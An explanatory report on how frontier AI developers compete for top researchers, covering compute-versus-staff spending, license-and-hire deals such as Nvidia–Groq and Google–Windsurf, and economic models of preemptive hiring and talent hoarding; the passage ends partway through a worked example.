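# Competing for top AI researchers: license-and-hire deals, pay wars and limits on moving jobs

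## Why do AI developers compete so hard for a small number of researchers?

The companies that build the most capable AI models compete for the small part of the industry's workforce that knows how to build them. They offer these people very large pay packages because each one can influence how a company spends billions of dollars on computing. They also hire whole teams out of startups, and use contracts and lawsuits to keep their own staff from joining rivals. Governments affect this competition too, because they decide who may cross a border to work.

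### What a frontier developer does

Frontier developers are the few companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability reached at the time. The research group Epoch AI counted five companies at the frontier of AI compute (the computing power that trains, tests and runs models) in late 2025: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs, Anthropic and SpaceXAI.

A model starts as a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. In the first stage, pretraining, thousands of chips process an enormous amount of text and other data, and software repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model gets slightly better at predicting the next piece of data. The developer then trains the model on examples of good answers and on tasks with a checkable result, such as writing a program that has to pass tests. Computing power limits how much training a developer can do,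 and the data limits what the model can learn. Staff clean the data, write the software and keep the chips running. Training also requires know-how to make a long series of choices, including which data to use and in what proportion, how large to make the model, how much to adjust the weights at each step, and when to stop.

Researchers make those choices, mostly by experiment. A researcher with an idea for a change trains one small model with it and another without it, then compares the two. If the change helps, researchers test whether it still helps at ten or a hundred times the size. AI agents now write much of the code for this work, and Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* lists an estimate that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, has recently doubled about every month. At the companies Epoch AI examined, most of the money spent on research compute goes on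 working out how to build a model, and the final training run, which produces the model customers use, accounts for only a small fraction.

People and machines therefore depend on each other. As Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts it, researchers without compute cannot find out which of their ideas work, and compute without researchers has nothing worth running. Tadepalli borrows a simple formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt to express this:

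software progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Software progress here means finding methods that produce a better model with the same amount of computing. Under the formula, doubling only the labor speeds up progress by about 46%, doubling only the compute speeds it up by about 37%, and doubling both doubles the speed. If either input is zero, there is no progress. The exponents are assumptions, and "labor" includes work by AI as well as by people, but the formula offers a reasonable first explanation of why a company with tens of billions of dollars in chips still worries about who chooses the experiments.

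### Tacit knowledge and research taste

Some of what a good researcher knows is in published papers. The part that employers pay most for usually is not.

Tacit knowledge is know-how that nobody has fully written down, such as which training methods failed and why. A team might find a change that makes a small model learn faster and want to use it in a run that will occupy a data center for two months. A colleague who saw a similar change tried at another company may remember that training went well for three weeks before the model's errors rose sharply and never came back down. That colleague can ask for an inexpensive test for this fault before anyone pays for the big run. A paper would probably not have helped, because researchers seldom publish failed runs. Meta made an exception in 2022, when it released the logbook of a large language model called OPT-175B. Hardware failures had forced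 its engineers to restart the run by hand at least 35 times in about two months. When the errors jumped, the engineers went back to an earlier saved copy and made smaller adjustments to the model from there. People who have worked on a run like that recognize the warning signs in the next one.

Research taste is skill in choosing which experiments to run and interpreting their results. Suppose a new mixture of training data raises a small model's mathematics score by two points. One researcher announces a gain and moves the whole team onto the new mixture. Another suspects the gain could be due to chance, so she repeats the experiment from a different random starting point and checks whether the new data contains questions from the mathematics test. If the gain disappears, she has saved the company weeks of computing. Research taste also helps researchers recognize when a disappointing result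 came from a bug and the idea deserves another try.

Knowing which methods have failed overlaps in practice with having good judgment about experiments. But a list of failed methods loses value as the methods change, while good judgment probably stays useful longer, and researchers take it with them when they move.

### Where the money goes

Frontier developers spend far more on compute than on people. Epoch AI has broken down the 2025 spending of Anthropic and two smaller Chinese developers. The Chinese figures come from the companies' stock market listing documents. Epoch AI calls its Anthropic estimate somewhat speculative because it relies on projections that the news site The Information reported in December 2025. Epoch AI also cannot separate Anthropic's staff costs from its other costs.

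| Company and period (total spending) | Research compute | Compute for serving customers | Staff | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 ($9.7 billion) | 42% | 28% | 30%, including other costs | in staff figure |
| MiniMax, January–September 2025 ($314 million) | 45% | 12% | 15% | 27% |
| Z.ai, January–June 2025 ($312 million) | 59% | 3% | 23% | 15% |

MiniMax spent about three times as much on research compute as on its staff, and Z.ai about two and a half times.

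Anthropic's filings for a stock-market listing in autumn 2026 give newer numbers. The company spent $9.863 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*, a research page for investors. *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026) reports employee compensation of $1.7 billion for the same quarter. Anthropic therefore spent nearly six dollars on computing for every dollar on people, although the compute figure includes the cost of serving customers as well as research.

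OpenAI's research and development spending rose from $7.81 billion in 2024 to $19.18 billion in 2025, TechSpot reported. Of the 2025 amount, $10.59 billion went to Microsoft, which rents computing power to OpenAI. In *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, the newsletter Where's Your Ed At, which published the accounts, takes this payment to be mostly the cost of training models. If so, compute made up at least 55% of OpenAI's research budget, and pay was part of the rest.

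Staff are still expensive. Anthropic's compensation cost averaged $106,920 per employee per month, or about $1.28 million a year, across everyone on the payroll. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) noted that the company may also use money from the listing to hire and retain staff. But a company with this cost structure can pay a few people extraordinary amounts without adding much to its total costs, and it loses more from badly chosen experiments than from overpaying a researcher.

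### What one researcher could be worth

A simple sum shows how pay can reach hundreds of millions of dollars. The inputs are an illustration, and no company has reported them. Suppose a developer spends $20 billion a year on research compute, and one person's choices make that compute 1% more productive. The developer then gets from its $20 billion what would otherwise have cost it $20.2 billion:

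$20 billion × 1% = $200 million a year

On that reasoning the person is worth about $200 million a year, as much as Anthropic spends on roughly 156 average employees.

The $20 billion figure is realistic for the largest developers. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. An earlier Epoch AI projection put research at about $9 billion of the 2025 total, a little over half. The 1% figure is weaker because nobody knows how to measure it. It must be far lower for most employees, since a company has thousands of them.

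Pay rose quickly, even though the researchers had not changed, because the value of a 1% improvement grows with the compute bill. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. One percent of that bill was about $4 million a year in 2023 and close to $400 million a year at the 2026 pace. At MiniMax, 1% of nine months' research compute was about $1.4 million. A small developer therefore cannot sensibly match a large one's offer for the same researcher, even if both agree on how good that researcher is. This makes the offers Meta began making in 2025, one of them reportedly worth more than $1 billion, look less strange than they did in the headlines, though it doesn't show that they were worth the money.

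The calculation leaves out a good deal, most obviously teamwork. A new training method is worth little until engineers get it to run on tens of thousands of chips, and a researcher who thrived among particular colleagues may do much less without them. If each member of a successful team were credited with the gain that would have been lost without them, the credits would add up to more than the total gain.

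Luck also matters. With hundreds of researchers backing different ideas, some will have several successes in a row by chance. Employers struggle to tell this luck from good taste because no developer trains its flagship model both with and without a given person on the team. They rely instead on reputation, papers with very long author lists, and what former colleagues tell them.

If the next available candidate would have made most of the same choices, the employer gains only the difference between the two, which might be a tenth of a percent instead of one percent. But this estimate includes only the computing saved. If the researcher's work brings a better model to market some months before a rival's, the extra sales could be worth more than the saving.

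### How many such people there are

Nobody has a good count of the people who could lead this kind of work. Press estimates in 2025 ranged from a few dozen to about a thousand worldwide. For comparison, dividing Anthropic's total compensation by its average compensation suggests it has about 5,300 employees, so the estimates range from less than 1% to about 20% of one company's staff.

This range is too wide to be much of an estimate, and there are reasons to distrust both ends. The numbers come largely from recruiters, executives and investors, some of whom benefit when talent looks scarce. The sources also don't share a definition. "Able to lead a frontier training effort" might mean directing the whole project or running one part of it, such as the training data, and the second group is much larger. Epoch AI describes frontier companies as having grown from small startups to thousands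 of full-time staff, but those totals include sales, legal and support employees, so they don't settle the number either.

People can show this ability only if they have access to an enormous amount of compute. Few companies own that much, so few people have had the chance. An unknown number of researchers at universities and smaller firms might do the job well but have no record to prove it. Part of the scarcity that employers pay for may therefore be a lack of experience, which would ease as more companies built large data centers and trained more people to use them.

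### Gaining a researcher, or denying one to a rival

An employer may want a researcher for the work they will do, and also to keep them from doing it elsewhere. Hiring away someone who would make a rival's compute 1% more productive sets the rival back, even if the new employer has little useful work for them. That setback may or may not justify the expense. Outsiders can't easily tell the two motives apart, because the offer looks the same either way and most hires probably involve some of both.

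Employers also worry that departing researchers will take know-how to rivals. A knowledge spillover is know-how that reaches rivals without their paying its originator. It spreads through papers, conversations and researchers who change jobs. Even researchers who take no documents may remember which approaches their old employer spent a year ruling out. The new employer pays the researcher but not the company that funded the failed experiments.

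According to Sacra, former OpenAI researchers led by Dario and Daniela Amodei founded Anthropic in 2021, and its first funding round raised $124 million. By the third quarter of 2026 it had revenue of almost $17 billion. This shows how much a departing group can build, but the founders' knowledge would have been of little use without the tens of billions of dollars that investors later supplied.

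### What the competition is for

Developers hope that hiring these researchers will give them a capability lead, which is how far one developer's best models are ahead of a rival's, usually measured in months. An analyst can measure the lead by taking the rival's best current score on a test and finding how long ago the leader first reached that score. Using this method, Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the best model with downloadable weights, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity skills. The lead between the same two developers can be larger on one test than on another, and tests of released models don't cover whatever a company has working internally.

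A lead of a few months can be worth a lot of money, because customers switch easily. Sacra observes that companies often use OpenAI's and Anthropic's models side by side and move work between them as new releases change which is better at a task. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 144% from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, but by only 47% from the second to the third. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes the slowdown partly to a period when Anthropic's models compared less well with competitors' models, but also mentions seasonal effects and customers' objections to how one model retains data. The evidence that a lost lead caused the slowdown is therefore suggestive at best, but a quarter like this makes an executive willing to bid very high for a researcher.

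Whether such bids work depends on whether holding the best people keeps a developer ahead, given that people leave and knowledge leaks. It also depends on how much individual researchers will matter as AI systems do more of the research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes how AI systems increasingly help to carry out that work. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's core business plan as having AI improve itself. If that plan succeeds, the few people still choosing the experiments might each direct far more computing than anyone does now, or their choices might stop mattering much.

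## How does a license-and-hire deal work?

In a license-and-hire deal, a large company hires a startup's key people and pays to use its technology, but doesn't buy the startup. The startup's owners keep their shares, and it continues as a separate company, often without most of the people who built it. Hutchinson (2026) calls this "practically an acquisition" in *The Rise of the Pracquisition*. Others call it a reverse acquihire, after the acquihire, an older kind of deal in which the buyer purchases the whole company, mainly to get its staff.

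### The acquihire

In the early 2010s Google, Facebook and other large technology companies bought many small startups whose products they didn't want. In 2012, for example, Google bought Sparrow, the maker of an email program, for its engineers. The presenter of Carnegie Council's *The Ethics of "Acqui-hires"* (2012), who had paid for Sparrow's program, asked why anyone would buy a company and then let its product die.

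Google could have offered the engineers jobs and paid their employer nothing. California law doesn't normally stop this, as Fortune's *Attack of the acqui hires* (2012) noted. Courts there won't enforce a noncompete, a contract term that bars a former employee from working for a rival for a set time. For *Acqui-hiring* (2013), Coyle and Polsky interviewed entrepreneurs, investors, buyers' representatives and lawyers to find out why buyers went to the extra trouble and expense.

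Coyle and Polsky concluded that buyers purchased startups instead of just hiring their engineers mainly for social reasons. An engineer who quits a startup leaves its investors with shares in a company that can no longer build anything, and she may need them to fund her next one. If the buyer purchases the company, the investors get some money and she keeps her reputation. Selling a startup to Google also carried more prestige than resigning to work there. According to Fortune, investors could also save face by boasting that the founders of Google "just had to have it".

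Coyle and Polsky also drew on prospect theory, in which people usually mind losing something more than never receiving it. In an acquihire, the buyer pays the investors directly, so the engineers never have to hand over money they already hold.

Tax also favored buying the company over hiring only its engineers. An engineer's share of the purchase price counts as a capital gain, which the US government taxes less heavily than pay. At today's top federal rates, and ignoring smaller levies, an engineer owes about $200,000 in tax on a $1 million long-term gain and $370,000 on the same amount in salary. But tax can't be the whole explanation, since a buyer may have to pay investors more than the engineers save. Another reason is that patents belong to the company, so a buyer who hires only the engineers doesn't get them.

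The hardest part of the negotiation was splitting the price. A buyer with $20 million could put most of it into the shares, which would benefit every shareholder, or into new pay packages for the engineers. Coyle and Polsky found no settled rule for this, but predicted that investors would come to expect at least their money back. Nolan, writing in the *Hastings Law Journal*, saw investors as the injured party and wanted courts to examine these sales more strictly. Hutchinson views the acquihire more favorably because every shareholder receives the same price per share, but that price doesn't include what the buyer spends on the engineers' pay packages.

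### From the first approach to new management

A license-and-hire deal begins with a list of people the buyer wants to hire. The buyer approaches the founders, who are usually on the list, and they discuss who else would come and what the startup's board would accept. This puts the founders in an awkward position, because they are negotiating their own jobs and also, as directors, the price that the company's other owners will receive.

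The buyer then makes individual job offers. Employees can refuse them, so the buyer can't be sure of getting the whole team. The offers usually include shares in the buyer that vest over several years, meaning the employee gradually earns the right to keep them. Someone who leaves early gives up any shares that haven't vested.

Alongside the offers, the startup licenses its technology to the buyer. The license may cover patents, software, chip designs or model weights. It is usually non-exclusive, so the startup can keep using the technology and license it to other companies. Lawyers have good reason to prefer a non-exclusive license because US merger rules can treat an exclusive one as the purchase of an asset. Hutchinson doubts that the startup's freedom to find other customers is worth much once the engineers have gone.

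The buyer also wants protection from lawsuits over the hiring, because the startup might accuse it of raiding the staff or accuse the staff of taking trade secrets. When Microsoft hired almost everyone at the chatbot developer Inflection in March 2024, it reportedly paid $620 million for a license and another $30 million for Inflection to waive its legal rights over the hiring. Inflection's investors also gave up their right to sue.

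The startup can then pass the money to its shareholders by paying a dividend or buying back some of their shares. This may take a while. Poolside, a coding-model developer that made a deal with Nvidia in August 2026, intends to pay its investors by the end of 2027, according to *Nvidia pays $6bn for Poolside's model factory* (Dina, 2026).

Finally, the board has to find someone to run what remains of the company. The chip startup Groq promoted its chief financial officer, Simon Edwards, after its chief executive and president left for Nvidia. Poolside didn't need a new leader because its three founders stayed.

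A license-and-hire deal can happen very quickly. The buyer doesn't take control of the startup, so the companies generally skip premerger review, in which companies notify US antitrust agencies of a large acquisition and wait before closing it. Hutchinson cites research finding that significant merger investigations last nearly a year on average. In that time, a rival could release several models or hire the same people. Antitrust agencies have still opened inquiries into some of these deals.

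### What the license fee is for

Microsoft paid $620 million for a license from Inflection, which looks like a lot if it mainly wanted the startup's people. Hutchinson argues that the fee compensates shareholders who might otherwise sue. Directors have a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to act in the interests of the company and its shareholders. A founder who takes a well-paid job at Microsoft and brings the staff along has harmed the startup's investors. If Microsoft also pays the startup for its technology, the board can defend the deal as an ordinary commercial sale, and the investors have less reason to complain.

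Google's deal with Character.AI, a chatbot company, fits this explanation well. Google paid $2.7 billion in August 2024 and rehired the researcher Noam Shazeer, a co-founder of the startup who has since moved to OpenAI. Hutchinson quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report in which people working on AI at Google said they didn't know what the company would do with the licensed technology.

But a license can be useful even if the buyer doesn't plan to use the startup's software. Engineers who rebuild what they made at their last job may infringe their old employer's patents or use its trade secrets. A license lets them continue that work. Their tacit knowledge may also be confidential, so permission to use it is worth paying for too.

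Some buyers do want the technology. Nvidia licensed designs from Groq in December 2025 and has put a product that uses them, the Groq 3 LPX, into full production. The product runs AI models quickly. Google appears to want the startup Mechanize's training environments to improve its own coding models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026). In these simulated workplaces, AI agents practice tasks and software grades the results.

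### The main deals

Most of the figures below come from Hutchinson, Dina and SiliconANGLE. The Windsurf figures and the number of people who left Character.AI come from press reports at the time.

| Deal | Date | Price | Staff hired | What the license covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–Inflection | March 2024 | About $650 million, including $30 million for the waiver | Almost all | AI models, with the right to resell them |
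| Amazon–Adept | June 2024 | Not disclosed | Co-founders and much of the core engineering team | AI models |
| Google–Character.AI | August 2024 | $2.7 billion | About 30 of 130 | Chatbot technology |
| Google–Windsurf | July 2025 | $2.4 billion | About 40 of 250 | Some of its AI coding technology |
| Nvidia–Enfabrica | September 2025 | Over $900 million in cash and stock | Chief executive and other key staff | Technology for connecting chips |
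| Nvidia–Groq | December 2025 | About $20 billion | 150–200 engineers, or about 90% of all staff | Chip designs for running AI models |
| Nvidia–Poolside | August 2026 | $6 billion, plus a $1 billion investment | Job offers to 109 people | Software for building AI models |
| Google–Mechanize | In talks, August 2026 | About $1.5 billion under discussion | Some specialists in testing and building models | Training environments and tests |

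Mechanize's place in the table is provisional because it is unclear whether its talks led to a signed deal. SiliconANGLE described the talks on August 5, 2026, citing Business Insider's sources.

Dividing price by headcount gives about $60 million for each person Google hired from Windsurf and $55 million for each job offer at Poolside. The prices also covered technology and shareholders' consent, so these figures are not the price of hiring one person, but they suggest how much a buyer will pay for a team of a few dozen.

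Meta's deal with Scale AI in June 2025 was a variant. Scale prepares the data that developers use to train models. Meta paid about $14 billion for 49% of Scale's shares and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead Meta's new AI laboratory. Hutchinson considers this friendlier to existing investors than a plain license, because Meta also loses money if the company it has weakened later fails. Because of the stake, several of Meta's rivals that were Scale customers, including Google, reportedly moved to cut back their business with Scale. Within about a month, Scale laid off 14% of its staff.

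### Nvidia and Groq in numbers

Groq designs chips that run trained models, so its engineers do a different job from the researchers who choose experiments at a frontier developer. But Nvidia has published more about what it paid for them than buyers usually do.

Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* states that the company licensed Groq's technology, hired some of its employees, and bought no shares, products or customer contracts. The price was $13.0 billion at closing and $4 billion within a year. Nvidia entered the later payment in its accounts at about $3.9 billion, because money due in a year is worth slightly less than money today. It then divided the total between two assets:

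$13.0 billion + $3.9 billion = $16.9 billion

$14.4 billion of goodwill + $2.5 billion of developed technology = $16.9 billion

By July 26, 2026, Nvidia (2026) had paid $2.9 billion of the deferred amount and still owed $986 million.

Goodwill is the part of a purchase price left over after accountants have valued everything they can identify. Suppose someone pays $1 million for a restaurant with no debts, whose kitchen equipment is worth $300,000 and whose lease is worth $100,000. The remaining $600,000 is goodwill. It might reflect cooks who work well together, regular customers, or the buyer's hope of opening a branch. US accounting rules don't allow a buyer to list a trained workforce as a separate asset, so goodwill also includes whatever the buyer paid for the staff.

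Goodwill made up 85% of what Nvidia recorded for Groq and was almost three times the total goodwill on Nvidia's books a year earlier. Nvidia attributed it primarily to the workforce and the future development of the licensed technology. Because Nvidia took over no customers or products, this goodwill reflects the price of a team more closely than most goodwill does.

The goodwill still covers more than the team. "Future development" includes chips that Nvidia's existing engineers will help design and its salespeople will sell. Nvidia also valued the technology at what it would cost to recreate, which could be much less than the technology will earn, and any value above that cost went into goodwill. Goodwill would also include any overpayment and anything Nvidia paid to keep the engineers away from a competitor.

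The number of people who moved is also uncertain. Shortly after the announcement, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported from sources close to the deal that about 90% of Groq's employees were joining Nvidia. *엔비디아 '그록 우회 인수' 소송전…주주들 "수십억달러 손실"* (권, 2026) put the number at 150 to 200 engineers. Both could be right if Groq had only about 170 to 220 employees, or if the second figure leaves out staff who weren't engineers. Dividing the goodwill by 150 to 200 people gives $72 million to $96 million each, which is best read as a rough upper limit on what Nvidia paid Groq for each engineer.

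Press reports valued the whole deal at $20 billion, about $3 billion more than the sum in Nvidia's accounts. *Groq遭起诉* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界, describes a lawsuit by two former Groq engineers who still hold shares. According to the lawsuit, $17 billion was the license fee and the other $3 billion was Nvidia stock for employees who moved. When employees must stay to earn stock, companies normally count it as pay, spread over the years in which they earn it. That would explain why Nvidia left the $3 billion out of the purchase price. If 150 to 200 people shared it, they would get $15 million to $20 million each on average, though the real split was probably very uneven.

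The structure also affects who pays tax. If Nvidia had bought Groq's shares, the shareholders would have received the price directly and Groq would have owed no tax on it. Because Nvidia paid for a license, the fee counts as Groq's income, according to the lawsuit. At the 21% federal rate, $17 billion of income would mean about $3.6 billion in tax before any deduction for past losses. Nvidia can deduct the goodwill from its taxable profits, which a buyer of shares usually can't do. At the same rate, that would save Nvidia about $3 billion over time. Tax had been one of the attractions of the acquihire for engineers and investors, but here much of the tax advantage went to the buyer.

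### Who receives what

Founders and the staff who move usually do best, because they receive money for their shares in the old company and a pay package at the new one. According to press reports, about half of Google's $2.4 billion for Windsurf went to investors and the other half to pay packages for the 40 or so people Google hired, an average of $30 million each. The split at Enfabrica isn't public.

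According to Axios, Groq employees who joined Nvidia received cash for the shares they had already earned. For the shares they hadn't yet earned, they received Nvidia stock of equal value, based on the $20 billion price, but had to stay at Nvidia to collect it. About 50 of them got cash for all their shares at once. Nvidia was therefore using much of the money to retain people.

Staff who remain depend on what the founders negotiate for them. Groq's remaining staff received cash for the shares they had earned and a package that included a financial interest in the continuing company. Groq also dropped the "vesting cliff", the initial period, usually a year, in which a new employee earns no shares, so people who had joined a few months earlier still received something. At Windsurf, by contrast, about 200 employees had spent months expecting OpenAI to buy the whole company for a reported $3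 billion, then learned in July 2025 that their chief executive was leaving for Google. Many stood to receive nothing from Google's payment.

An investor's return depends mainly on when they bought. Suppose a startup sold shares at $1 in its first year and $20 in its fourth. If a license deal pays every shareholder $10 a share, the early investor gets back ten times their money and the late one loses half. Late investors normally protect themselves with a liquidation preference, a right to get their money back before other shareholders receive anything. But this right applies when someone buys the company, and a license deal may not count as a purchase. Hutchinson expects investors to start writing contracts that extend the right to license deals.

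Buyers have usually paid enough for the startup's investors to avoid losses. Investors put $414 million into Adept, which was building AI agents, and got about that much back. Hutchinson cites an estimate that Inflection's early investors would receive 1.5 times their $225 million and later ones 1.1 times their $1.3 billion. These deals fit well with Coyle and Polsky's 2013 prediction that acquihires would develop a norm of giving investors their money back.

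The estimated payments to Inflection's investors, though, would total about $1.77 billion, over $1.1 billion more than Microsoft reportedly paid. Inflection had raised the $1.3 billion only nine months earlier, so unspent cash may have covered part of the gap, or the estimate may include the value of shares that investors kept. Even if the estimate is right, a 10% profit is a poor result for venture investors, who need a few very large successes to make up for the startups that fail. The annual rate is higher, about 14%, because the investors had waited less than a year.

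Character.AI's investors reportedly made 2.5 times their money, and Groq's most recent backers may have done even better. They invested in autumn 2025 at a valuation of nearly $7 billion, and Axios reported that shareholders would receive payments based on $20 billion, almost three times as much, with 85% paid up front. Tax on the license fee could have reduced their return. Poolside's investors are due to receive $6 billion and keep shares in a company that Nvidia valued at $12 billion before investing $1 billion of its own. Late investors therefore don't always do badly, especially when the buyer is as rich as Nvidia and the startup has something the buyer can use.

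### What became of the startups

Google's deal with Windsurf became public on a Friday. The following Monday, Cognition, another maker of AI coding tools, announced that it was buying the rest of the company, including the product, the brand and the remaining staff. Windsurf still had about $82 million in annual recurring revenue. The reported price was $250 million, roughly a tenth of what Google had paid for a license and 40 people. Cognition gave all the remaining employees a share in the proceeds and let them keep stock they hadn't yet earned. About three weeks later it laid off 30 of them and offered the others money to leave.

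Inflection, which had raised more than $1.5 billion to compete with OpenAI, gave up doing so and stopped trying to build the most capable models. Under a new chief executive, Sean White, it moved away from its consumer chatbot, Pi, and began selling AI systems to businesses. Its chief operating officer insisted, accurately, that it was "a wholly independent company". Adept also continued under new management, without the people who had led its research.

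Groq is doing better. It runs a cloud service that sells access to AI models, and it raised $650 million after the deal. In August 2026 it raised another round, with Nvidia participating, at a valuation of $3.5 billion, according to Dina. That is about half its valuation before Nvidia hired its engineers. Downing (2026), in *Former Groq engineers sue board over $20 billion Nvidia deal*, reported that Groq now plans to use Nvidia's Groq 3 LPX equipment. It will depend on Nvidia for a product based on its own designs.

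Character.AI did worst. After Shazeer left, it relied more on models from other developers and concentrated on its app, in which people talk to fictional characters. It kept its users but faced lawsuits over the deaths of some who were minors, and in late 2025 it stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations with its chatbots. It announced its bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). In early December a buyer won its platform at auction with a bid of over $32 million, subject to court approval, according to the company's announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The company says the service will keep running. Google had paid $2.7 billion two years earlier, but mainly for people who no longer worked at Character.AI. It is hard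 to tell how much their departure contributed to the bankruptcy, because the company could have faced the same lawsuits if Shazeer had stayed.

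## When does it pay to hire researchers to keep them from a rival?

When Google hired Windsurf's leaders, it also kept them from OpenAI. *Acquihiring for Monopsony Power Discussion*, by the economist Cestone, describes skilled labor as an essential input that a company can keep from competitors to stop them from entering its market or growing. Whether this pays depends largely on how many other people could give the rival the same help.

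### A bidding contest for one researcher

The standard analysis comes from research on patents. In *Preemptive Patenting and the Persistence of Monopoly* (1982), Gilbert and Newbery compared what a monopolist and a company hoping to enter its market would pay for the patent on a new product. The monopolist would pay more whenever entry would reduce the two companies' total profit, as Delbono and Lambertini explain in *Innovation and the persistence of monopoly under diseconomies of scope or scale* (2022). It might buy the patent and never use it.

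The same reasoning applies to hiring a researcher. In this invented example, a leader and a follower both want to hire someone who knows the method behind the leader's advantage. If the follower hires her, it catches up.

| Who hires her | Leader's yearly profit | Follower's yearly profit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader, which stays ahead | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| Follower, which draws level | 4 | 3 | 7 |

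Hiring her is worth 10 − 4 = 6 to the leader and 3 − 1 = 2 to the follower. The leader can win with an offer slightly above 2 and come out almost 4 better off, even if she does no work. It can outbid the follower because competition between equals lowers prices, which costs the two companies a total of 4 and benefits their customers.

The result reverses if the companies sell to different customers. Suppose that hiring the researcher would let the follower draw level, leaving the leader with 7 and the follower with 5. Their total would rise from 11 to 12, so the follower would pay up to 4 for the researcher and the leader only 3. Delbono and Lambertini found a similar reversal when two products differ enough and the established company finds it costly to make both. Business customers already move work between OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, so the frontier developers are probably closer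 to the example in the table.

Now suppose n people know the method and the follower needs only one of them. The leader has to pay 2 for each, or 2n in total, to protect a profit of 6. It breaks even at three people and loses money at four. If it hires all but one, it has wasted the whole amount. Tauman, Weiss and Zhao (2017) describe the same limit in Gilbert and Newbery's work: buying a patent to block entry pays only if it costs less than the profit it protects.

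Because of this limit, a leading company can't realistically keep general research ability from its rivals if something like a thousand people have it. It is more realistic to keep back a particular piece of tacit knowledge that perhaps three people in the world have, such as how to stop one kind of training run from failing. But the company's own staff usually know its methods best, so it has to count them among the people who could take that knowledge to a rival, and pay them enough to stay.

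Gilbert and Newbery also assumed that the bidders know what they are buying. Reinganum (1983) modeled a race for an invention good enough to displace the existing product, in which nobody knows who will succeed. The newcomer had the stronger incentive to invent, because the established company would partly be replacing profits it already earned. Delbono and Lambertini warn that uncertainty alone doesn't explain the difference, since the two models also make different assumptions about costs and products. Still, a researcher's next idea is much less certain than a finished patent, so the bidding example probably overstates the leader's advantage.

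### Paying staff not to become rivals

A researcher can also leave to start a rival. Pakes and Nitzan (1983) studied this in *Optimum Contracts for Research Personnel, Research Employment, and the Establishment of "Rival" Enterprises*. In their model, a scientist learns something valuable on a project and can then use it in her own company. The employer knows this when it hires her and designs her pay accordingly.

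Suppose an employer will earn 10 if a scientist stays and 5 if she leaves to start her own company, which would earn her 3. Any bonus between 3 and 5 makes both better off than if she left. If her company would serve different customers and cost the employer only 2, keeping her would take a bonus larger than the employer's loss, and the two would earn more in total if she left. Pakes and Nitzan therefore expected scientists to leave mainly when a separate company would raise the combined profit. They also found that scientists who expect a later reward will accept lower pay at the start, so the employer doesn't necessarily bear the cost of their freedom to leave.

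This helps explain why AI developers give researchers shares that vest over several years. But the bonus must match what a researcher expects to earn from starting her own company, and that amount is now very large because investors are willing to finance new laboratories. Money also may not settle a disagreement about how to develop AI. And a developer that pays one potential founder to stay may have to pay everyone else who could start the same company.

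### Talent hoarding

The owner of an unused patent can still sell it to someone who will use it. In *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"* (1982), Salant objected that their result relied on an unstated assumption that the winner couldn't sell the patent. If resale is allowed, a newcomer that develops technology more efficiently wins the race after all.

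*Startup Acquisitions* (Benkert, Letina and Liu, 2023) builds its model of acquihires on the fact that a company can't sell its employees. It defines talent hoarding as employing people who could be more productive elsewhere, which is a little narrower than hiring partly to keep people from rivals.

The model has two equal companies that compete with each other, and a startup. The startup is in an unrelated market, so the buyer can't have the usual suspected motive of eliminating a future competitor. Each company is either a good or a poor match for the startup's team, and only that company knows which. One company discovers the startup first and can make an offer before the other has heard of it.

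Suppose each company earns 10 and the startup earns 3, which is also its price. A well-matched buyer would earn 16 before paying for the startup and leave its competitor with 6. A poorly matched buyer would earn 12 and leave its competitor with 9. If its competitor would not buy the startup, a poorly matched company would lose by buying it, because it would have 12 − 3 = 9 left instead of 10.

But if it passes, there is a probability λ that its competitor is a good match for the team. The first company then expects 10 − 4λ if it passes and 9 if it buys, so it buys whenever λ is at least 25%. It knowingly buys at a loss because it could lose more if the competitor got the team. The team would have produced more at the startup, and more still at a well-matched competitor.

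Benkert and colleagues also considered consumers, who lose the startup's product but gain something from a more efficient buyer. When good matches benefit consumers overall and poor matches harm them, banning acquihires helps only if good matches are neither very rare nor very common. If they are very rare, hoarding isn't worth the price, and if they are very common, most purchases put the team to good use.

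The result weakens when both companies know about the startup and bid at once. With the numbers above, the well-matched company would pay up to 16 − 9 = 7 and the poorly matched one up to 12 − 6 = 6, so the team goes to the company where it is more useful. Hoarding also costs more if the startup can bargain for half the gains from a sale, which raises the probability needed to justify it from 25% to 40%.

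Technology has the opposite effect. If the startup also owns useful technology, a poorly matched buyer can license the technology to its competitor and keep the people, using the licensing income to help pay for hoarding them.

### Buying out the other employer

In *Acquihiring for Monopsony Power*, Bar-Isaac, Johnson and Nocke (2024) explain why a company would buy a startup instead of hiring its staff, a question Benkert and colleagues don't address. Their explanation is less friendly than the social norms Coyle and Polsky described. Monopsony is a market with only one employer, which can set wages low because workers have nowhere else to go. In their model, the buyer pays the startup's owners to stop competing for their own employee.

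Suppose an engineer produces 10 a year at a startup and would produce 12 at a large company. She values the startup's mission and atmosphere at 3, and the lowest wage she will take is 2. If the large company tries to poach her, the startup can keep her with a wage of 9, because 9 plus the 3 she gets from working there equals 12, the most the large company could pay.

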